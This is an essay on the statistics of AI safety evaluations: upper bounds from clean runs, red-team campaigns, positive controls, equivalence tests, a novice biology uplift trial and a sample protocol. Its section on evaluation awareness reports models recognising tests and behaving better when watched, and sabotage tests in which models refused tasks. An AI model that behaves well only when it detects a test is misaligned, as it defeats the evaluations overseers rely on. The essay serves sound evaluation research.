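Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each request, and each request is an independent trial. The chance of a harmless answer is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

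(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The bound is therefore close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With 2,100 prompts and no harmful answers, the bound falls to 0.14%, or about one in 700. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%. It is about 3.7/*n* for *n* prompts, or 0.71% for 520, so the plan should state which bound the decision rule uses.

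Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

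In 1983, the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave an example of how little a short run without harm can prove. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two dyes were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

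The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not a best estimate of it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) reanalysed the dye example, assuming that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one. After 167 clean cases, they estimated the risk at 0.022%, with a 95% chance that it was below 0.11%. They argue that analysts should use their prior knowledge. In AI safety, that knowledge often comes from the developer, who also benefits from a low estimate, so a bound that needs no prior is easier for outsiders to accept.

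Winkler and his co-authors also show that a cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the cautious bound made the danger look smaller. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a monitor that flags sabotage for the first time after thousands of runs without a false alarm.

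### How often an unsafe model passes

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known harm rate *p* will produce no harmful outputs in the test. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the test needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) prompts.

| True harm rate | Passes 520 prompts cleanly | Passes 2,100 prompts cleanly | Prompts needed to hold this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost never | 299 |
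| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |

A model that gives one harmful answer per thousand requests is more likely than not to pass a test the size of AdvBench. If users sent it 100,000 such requests a month, it would give about 100 harmful answers.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur, applies these calculations to eight public test suites. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. She does not claim the mathematics is new, and anyone can check the figures above with a calculator. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few reliable estimates for current models.

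### Why a clean run says little about rare harms

The likelihood ratio described earlier shows how far a clean run should change anyone's mind. If *p*₁ is a harm rate that would make the model unsafe and *p*₀ a rate that would be acceptable, the ratio for a clean run is:

[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. The table shows the ratio for 520 prompts when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one. The last column is based on even prior odds that the model is unsafe.

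| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is unsafe after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The ratio is approximately e^(−*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)), so the strength of the evidence depends on how many more harmful outputs we would expect from an unsafe model than from an acceptable one. In the first row, an unsafe model would average 5.2 harmful answers in 520 and an acceptable one 2.6, so a result of zero is unlikely from either but much less likely from the unsafe model. In the last row, even the unsafe model would average 0.05, so both would almost certainly pass.

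Setting the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one is arbitrary, but a stricter choice would still leave the test weak at low unsafe rates. If only a model that never did harm were acceptable, the ratio would still be 0.59 for an unsafe rate of 0.1% and 0.95 for a rate of 0.01%. With the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one, reaching the ratio of 0.01 required by the earlier calculation (for *L* = 100 and even odds) would take 915 clean prompts for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

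For common harms, requiring a clean run can be too strict. An acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5% would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 7% of the time. One harmful answer in 520 would still favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15 for 1% relative to 0.5%. For rare harms, a single failure is much more informative than a clean run. In the last row of the table, one harmful answer would nearly double the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean run would lower them by less than 3%.

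Enlarging the benchmark eventually becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that 100,000 prompts without a harmful output would not halve the odds of danger if the unsafe rate were below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, the case for release has to rest on other evidence, such as tests of whether the model can do the harmful task at all. A stricter scoring rule can help by counting partial or borderline assistance as a failure, which makes failures more common. A run with no failures then puts an upper limit on the rate of partial assistance, and the evaluators have to explain how that rate relates to the harm they fear.

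### What a larger sample cannot repair

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any report of no harmful events: how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. All the calculations so far concern the first question and assume that the researchers looked thoroughly.

Test prompts may be unlike the requests that people will send. The upper bound applies only to the kind of request the evaluators sampled. A model could pass 100,000 English prompts yet fail on the same requests in another language or in code. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18, while the similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was 0.057. This is weak evidence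 against the benchmarks, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users and an attack benchmark should differ from ordinary queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for a fairer comparison.

Evaluators may also fail to draw out what the model can do (weak elicitation). In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the main remedies, including better prompts, extra training on the type of task, getting past safeguards and giving the model tools. UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might, and that the science was too young to certify a system as safe. It also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't show that the model is harmless in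 another.

Refusals cause a similar problem in tests for hidden misbehaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage. A model that refuses a task cannot secretly sabotage it. If a model refused 200 of 500 tasks and did the rest honestly, the upper bound on its sabotage rate in the tasks it accepts would be based on 300 tasks, which makes it 1.0% rather than 0.6%.

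### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of prompts. If it recognised 90% of them, only about 52 of 520 clean answers would show how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, and the upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs in those situations would rise from 0.57% to about 5.7%. If it recognised every prompt, the test would give no upper bound for those situations. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may misbehave in a simulation where it expects no consequences.

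*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether evaluators were likely to score the output. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They reported the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

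Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but developers have released newer models since. The measurements have known distortions. For example, all the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use. The real-use transcripts also came from public collections, which may not match any company's traffic.

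Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured an ability, not whether models use it unprompted. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests without being asked in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

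Evaluators can't conclude that a model is unaware of a test just because its answers don't mention one. Heidari and colleagues examined the internal activations of six open-weight models, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. At the best layer of each model, a signal in the activations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, though at some layers the signal was no better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show it.

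Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text and found a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the tool detected signs of test awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The tool also detected such signs in about 4% of real conversations, so results just above 5% are weak evidence of test awareness.

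Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Bharadwaj summarises work by UK AISI and the company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. That study covers only stated awareness, and a model may change its behaviour when it detects a test without saying so.

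The most direct experiments alter the model's activations. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had been improving its behaviour. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the internal direction for evaluation awareness overlaps with the one for refusal. Suppressing one may weaken the other, so a model could misbehave more because it refuses less.

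This evidence is strong enough that evaluators shouldn't assume awareness is harmless, though it doesn't show that awareness invalidates every clean run. Evaluators can measure how easily models recognise their test and try to make it harder to recognise. UK AISI built a tool that simulates realistic working environments for this purpose. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a plausible task mattered more than a realistic setting, which suggests improving the task first.

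### Positive controls

A positive control is a system known to have the property under test. Evaluators run the same test on it to check that the test can detect that property. Without a positive control, a test with no harmful outputs could mean either that the model is harmless or that the test doesn't work.

For example, a developer who tests a coding model for sabotage could train a copy that sabotages 5% of its tasks. Over 520 tasks, the copy should sabotage about 26. If the evaluators find none of these, then finding no sabotage by the real model is not evidence that it is safe. If they find five, they are catching about a fifth, and the upper bound on the real model's sabotage rate rises from 0.57% to about 3%. Automated judges need the same check. OpenAI's Moderation tool caught only 13 of 48 successful attacks in the comparison of scorers described earlier. At that rate, 520 answers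 with no flags would give an upper bound of 2.1%.

The control must also be about as hard to catch as the system it stands in for. Catching a copy that sabotages tasks crudely shows only that the test can detect crude sabotage. If the real model recognises that it is being tested and the copy doesn't, the control will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

Researchers have therefore begun to build controls for evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents a model that produces a particular marker more often when its instructions describe the situation as an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker almost to zero, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test deployed models. This suggests that evaluators may not be able to disguise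 a test by telling a model that it is deployed. Researchers can try new methods for detecting unspoken awareness on this model first.

### Why a red-team campaign is one trial

The prompts in an adaptive red-team campaign aren't independent, because attackers read each answer and use it to choose the next prompt. The prompts also come from the same attackers, who may have missed the one approach that works. If 100 prompts fail, the rule of three therefore doesn't justify reporting an upper bound of 3%. Users also face attackers who keep trying, so the relevant measure is the chance that a whole campaign succeeds.

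If each attack campaign counts as one observation, a single failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95%, at 95% confidence, on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Five failures by different attackers who don't know about earlier attempts lower the bound to 45%, and it takes 59 such failures to bring it below 5%. Near-copies of the same prompt in a fixed benchmark also provide less evidence than their number suggests.

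Few developers can pay for 59 campaigns, but a positive control can make a smaller number informative. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable after *n* failed campaigns is [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ. With rates of 90% and 10%, as in the earlier example, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.11. If the attackers broke 85% of acceptable models instead, five failed campaigns would give only 0.13. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore doesn't prove that a test is good, because the attackers may break acceptable models nearly as often.

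Evaluators can estimate *q*₁ by running campaigns against the control. Even if all ten campaigns succeed, the 95% lower bound on *q*₁ is only 74%. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. If evaluators have none, they should use the highest plausible value, which makes a clean run weaker evidence.

### Wording the result of a clean run

The report should first give the number of harmful outputs and the number of independent trials. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public model reports found only one harm-rate result that stated both numbers exactly. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which safeguards were on and how they elicited the model's abilities. Readers need these details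 to tell a model that can't do something from one that nobody tested hard enough.

The table lists claims that a test with no harmful outputs cannot support, and gives supportable wording for each. The figures are invented, except for the bound and the pass rate, which are calculated.

| Do not write | Write |
|---|---|
| "The model does not comply with harmful requests." | "The model gave no harmful answers to 520 requests, each tried once. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its harmful-compliance rate for requests of this kind is 0.57%." |
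| "The model is safe to release." | "The result meets the condition we set on 3 March, that the upper bound be below 1%. It does not cover other harms." |
| "Testing ruled out catastrophic misuse." | "A model that gave such help once in 10,000 requests would pass this test 95% of the time. Our decision therefore rests on the capability tests." |
| "The model withstood 100 attacks." | "One campaign of 100 prompts failed. The same procedure broke our control model in nine of ten campaigns." |
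| "The model cannot do the task." | "The model completed none of 300 tasks with the tools and training listed. A control model completed 180. Better elicitation might change the result." |
| "The model does not sabotage research." | "We found no sabotage in the 300 tasks the model accepted; it refused 200 others. It mentioned being tested in 40 of the 300, and we do not know how often it recognised the test without saying so." |

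## What a study that finds no difference shows

When a test produces no harmful outputs, evaluators can calculate an upper bound on their rate from the number of trials alone. Studies that compare two models, or people with and without AI, more often find some failures or successes in both groups and no statistically significant difference between them. To support a claim that the groups are alike, evaluators have to state the smallest difference that would matter and show that the true difference is smaller. A nonsignificant result is not enough to show this.

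### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled only 100. Even if the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the chance of a significant result would have been only 5%, about the same as if there had been no difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

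Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five gave a significant result, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. The other 19 were not evidence against the drugs, and doctors took years to recognise how well the treatment worked.

Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to wait for positive evidence before adopting a new treatment, but they question whether an absence of evidence justifies doing nothing in matters of public health. AI safety evaluations have the same problem, because a study can find no evidence of uplift either because the model is harmless or because the trial was too small to detect any.

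A confidence interval helps to distinguish evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence for one. Altman and Bland's (2004) letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticises a paper that called removing children's adenoids ineffective against ear infections. The researchers had looked for a 25-percentage-point reduction in risk, and their confidence interval still included a reduction of 18 points. They could have claimed that the benefit was probably below 25 points, but not that there was none.

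### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test works like the non-inferiority test described earlier, but in both directions. If the margin is *m*, the evaluators test two null hypotheses, each at the 5% level:

- The new system's rate is higher by *m* or more.
- The new system's rate is lower by *m* or more.

If evaluators reject the null hypotheses of both one-sided tests, they can claim equivalence. As with co-primary endpoints, they need no correction for multiplicity. They reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

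Suppose a developer compares a compressed copy of a model with the original and sets a margin of two percentage points. The original gives harmful answers to 8.0% of requests and the copy to 8.5%. The table shows what the developer could conclude from these invented rates at three sample sizes.

| Requests per model | p-value for "no difference" | 90% interval for the change (points) | Equivalent within two points? |
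|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.86 | −4.0 to +5.0 | not shown |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | −0.9 to +1.9 | yes |
| 50,000 | 0.004 | +0.2 to +0.8 | yes |

With 200 requests, the difference is far from significant, but the copy could be five points worse. With 50,000 requests, the difference is significant but too small to matter. A study can therefore show both a significant difference and equivalence, or neither.

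Drug researchers once tried to use the ordinary test for a difference to show that two formulations of a drug were equivalent. They concluded that the formulations were equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had an estimated 80% power to detect an important difference. Schuirmann (1987) called this the Power Approach and compared it with the two one-sided tests in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*.

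The developer's example shows why the Power Approach is a poor substitute. About 3,000 requests per model would give 80% power to detect a two-point difference, so if the copy really were two points worse, the developer would miss the difference 20% of the time and wrongly declare the models equivalent. The two one-sided tests limit that risk to 5%. With 50,000 requests, the Power Approach leads to the opposite error. The half-point difference becomes statistically significant, so the developer can't declare equivalence because it collected more data.

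If only an increase in harm would matter, as in an uplift trial meant to rule out danger, the developer needs to run only the first (upper) test. This is called a non-inferiority test.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers describe it as the largest and longest such trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models before being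 assigned.

Participants worked alone with low-risk materials on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The primary endpoint, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues counted people who dropped out as non-completers. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a higher success rate with AI.

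In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.76. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Active Site's summary of its own study, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

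### Why the trial was less informative than planned

Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In groups of this size, those rates would have produced about 45 completions, but the study had nine.

A primary endpoint that requires people to complete every task in a set is very sensitive to errors of this kind. The planners expected 58.5% and 42% of the internet group to complete two of the core tasks, molecular cloning and virus production. About 18% and 12% did, respectively.

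Other people were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Overall, the median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%.

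Hong and colleagues also lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original value, after the laboratory work had ended but before they knew which participants were in which group. They did this because they had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold, and they set the new one to match what their own staff could achieve. They also replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better.

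Blinding made it hard to choose either change to favour one group. Lowering the threshold could only add successes, so the original threshold would have produced nine completions or fewer, and the primary result would have been no more informative. But the amendment means the 5.2% and 6.6% describe an easier task than the one originally planned.

### Power calculated after the results

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power. Using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, they estimated about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio compares the odds of success, not the rates, so these ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4%, or about 1.9 and 2.65 times the internet group's rate.

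Statisticians have long criticised power calculations done after a study. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call using them to interpret non-significant results "fundamentally flawed". The best-known version, observed power, is the chance of detecting an effect of the size the study found. The University of Texas' *Common Misteaks* explains that this is typically just a transformation of the p-value. In a standard two-sided test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, 0.10 gives 38% and 0.30 gives 18%. Every non-significant result therefore looks underpowered, however large the study was.

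In the Hong trial, observed power would be about 2%, only because the AI group did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues avoided this circularity by taking the baseline rate from the data but choosing the effect sizes separately, so their figures show how sensitive the trial was to effects that might matter. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) supports this distinction, citing a warning against extending the criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after data collection. It also objects to treating power calculated before a study as automatically better. The Hong trial's planned power of 90%, for example, depended on guesses that turned out to be wrong.

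Calculating power from an observed baseline still has weaknesses. The baseline here comes from five successes among 76 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%. Across that range, the power to detect an odds ratio of 3 would vary from about 40% to nearly 90%. Readers also can't tell from a power figure which effects the results rule out.

Researchers sometimes report the smallest effect their study could reliably have detected. *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a commentary on the 2001 paper, defends this as a rough guide to uncertainty but describes the confidence interval as much better for this purpose. The recalculated power explains why the Hong trial's interval is so wide and should help with planning the next trial, but conclusions about what this trial showed should be based on the interval.

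### Which effects the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to show superiority, and their paper gives no equivalence margin. A margin would count as prespecified only if it appeared in the plans they registered before unblinding. The margins below are therefore an aid to interpreting the result, not a planned test. The 95% interval comes from the paper. The 90% interval, calculated by the same method, runs from about 0.28 to 2.20 and corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

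| Uplift ratio | Reason for considering it | Excluded by the 95% interval? | Excluded by the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI doubles the success rate | no | no |
| 2.15 | The effect assumed in the plan (40.4% ÷ 18.8%) | no | no |
| 2.5 | Shows the effect of the interval chosen | no | yes |
| 2.8 | Anthropic's lower threshold, set for written plans | yes | yes |
| 5 | Example of an effect of concern in Vaccaro and colleagues | yes | yes |

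The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift and weak evidence against a doubling. Using the baseline rate that best fits the results under each hypothesis, the results are about 39 times as probable with no effect as with a fivefold uplift, but only 2.6 times as probable with no effect as with a doubling. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling when AI makes no difference, a trial with the same baseline rate would need roughly 370 people in each group, almost five times as many as took part.

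The scale on which a margin is expressed matters as much as its size. In percentage points, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.9 to a rise of 6.9, which clearly rules out the planned rise of 21.6. Expressed as a ratio, the planned effect was 2.15, which the trial does not rule out. The two scales give different results because the internet group's success rate was much lower than planned. A protocol that gives the margin on both scales has to state which one determines the verdict.

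Forecasts can help justify a margin. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A reader who accepts these forecasts and considers that increase unacceptable has a reason to treat a fivefold uplift as too much. But the forecasts are opinions about a rare event, and a reader who would reject even a smaller increase needs a stricter margin.

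Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the real result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. This moderate reaction is reasonable, because the trial ruled out very large effects but not smaller ones. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for all of the change.

### The secondary and pooled results

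The secondary endpoints were success on each of four tasks. The table also includes the warm-up task, micropipetting.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
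| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded in cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for having four secondary endpoints because, they argued, each task tests a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

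The AI group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), but the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access improved performance on this task, which is a stronger claim than the main analysis of success rates supports.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model, the true value had a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

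This interval and the primary one both end at 2.62 by coincidence. The pooled figure describes success on a single task. An uplift of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would multiply to about 2.9 over the whole sequence, so a limit on uplift for one task is not a limit on uplift for the sequence. For the core sequence, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's summary gives this range, rounded to 0.69 to 2.4, as its best estimate of uplift right after the primary result, so a reader could easily mistake it for the result of the planned analysis.

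### Whether the later findings should change the verdict

The case for giving weight to the other measures is that nine completions are too few to reveal a modest effect, while the other measures capture much more of what happened in the laboratory. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site argues that the finer measures can detect differences better because their success rates are closer to 50%. It would be odd for a safety evaluator, who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm, to discard such a consistent pattern because the primary endpoint was too hard.

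One objection to the pooled analysis is that the researchers chose it after the planned analysis had proved uninformative. Marcus's reading of OpenAI's GPT-4 study has the same weakness. The 21 steps are also not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, and Active Site concedes that single tasks measure end-to-end success less directly. Even taken at face value, the pooled interval is consistent with no effect.

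The verdict should rest on the second argument, but the first should influence what happens next. The planned analysis did not show uplift, and the pooled one does not change that. On the margins that matter most, neither analysis excludes a doubling of success on the core sequence, and both exclude a fivefold rise. But an 85.5% probability of some benefit is a good reason to run a larger trial, and to consider a measure of partial progress as its primary endpoint. It could also justify precautions in the meantime if their burden is small compared with the harm.

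Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. That conclusion is fair if a substantial increase means more than about 2.6 times, but not if it means a doubling. They also warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Participants may not have used the models as effectively as possible, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Newer models or more skilled users could produce a different result.

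### A paragraph for the protocol

Much of the argument over this trial is about matters that evaluators can settle in one paragraph of the protocol, before the data arrive. The template below is for a study that tests whether AI increases a dangerous ability. Evaluators replace the words in italics with their own.

> **What a null result would show.** The primary endpoint is *exact definition*, compared between *people using this AI system* and *the comparison group*. The smallest effect of concern is *margin, on one named scale*, because *reason*. A p-value above 0.05 will not, by itself, count as evidence of safety. If the upper limit of the *90% or 95%* confidence interval is below the margin, we will conclude that the system raises *the endpoint* by less than *margin* for *these people, tasks and period*. If the interval includes the margin, we will call the result inconclusive and *cautious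 action* until *further study*. Our sample size assumes a success rate of *figure* in the comparison group, based on *evidence*. If the two groups together produce fewer than *number* successes, we do not expect to be able to exclude the margin, and will *extend the study under a stated rule, or report it as inconclusive*. Even if we exclude the margin, the effect may not be zero, and it may be larger for *more skilled users, later models or other tasks*. Secondary and exploratory results may lead us to add precautions or plan another study, but we will not use them to treat an inconclusive result as evidence of safety.

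## A worked protocol with its sample size and possible verdicts

A developer who has chosen an endpoint and a decision rule must still work out how many prompts the test needs. In the example below, all the rates and thresholds are invented. The developer has retrained its current model to refuse more harmful requests and must decide whether to switch to the retrained version. Switching would disrupt customers' products, so the developer wants harmful compliance to fall by more than one percentage point.

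### The protocol

| Item | What the invented protocol specifies |
|---|---|
| Systems | The current and retrained models, with the release filters and sampling settings that users get |
| Prompts | 955 harmful requests, in 191 families of five rewordings; both models answer every prompt once |
| Primary endpoint | The retrained model's harmful-compliance rate minus the current model's, in percentage points |
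| Scoring | An automated judge of a fixed version scores every answer. Two people who do not know which model wrote an answer then label both answers to every prompt on which the judge scored the models differently, and to 200 of the other prompts, chosen at random. Their labels replace the judge's. If they overrule it on more than two of the 200, they label everything. |
| Irregular runs | A refusal counts as harmless. Evaluators repeat a crashed run up to three times. An answer that is still missing counts as harmful for the retrained model and harmless for the current one. |
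| Expected result | A fall from 8% to 4% |
| Decision rule | Condition met if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below −1 point, not met if it all lies above −1, and otherwise inconclusive |
| Guardrail | On 1,577 unrelated harmless requests, the 95% interval for the change in refusals must end below +2 points |
| Action | The developer adopts the retrained model only if it meets the condition and passes the guardrail. Otherwise it keeps the current model. |
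| Analysis | One analysis, after both models have answered every prompt, with standard errors that allow for the families |
| After an inconclusive result | The developer adds no prompts to this test. A new test needs a new protocol and fresh prompts, and its report must mention this attempt. |
| Other measures | Privacy and jailbreak results are secondary. They may lead the developer to add safeguards, but cannot turn an inconclusive result into a pass. |

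The scoring rule has people check disagreements because these determine the result. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar check in its study of whether a method of running language models faster weakens their refusals. The automated judge measured a rise in harmful compliance of 18.4 points for one model and 6.6 for another. Human annotators who counted only clearly harmful answers measured rises of 13.6 and 2.5 points, and the 2.5-point rise was no longer statistically significant. When they also counted partial compliance, the rises were 17.0 and 4.7 points.

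### Sample size for a paired comparison

Both models answer the same prompts, so each prompt has one of four outcomes. The developer expects these shares:

| | Retrained model answers harmfully | Retrained model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model answers harmfully | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Current model does not | 1% | 91% | 92% |
| Total | 4% | 96% | 100% |

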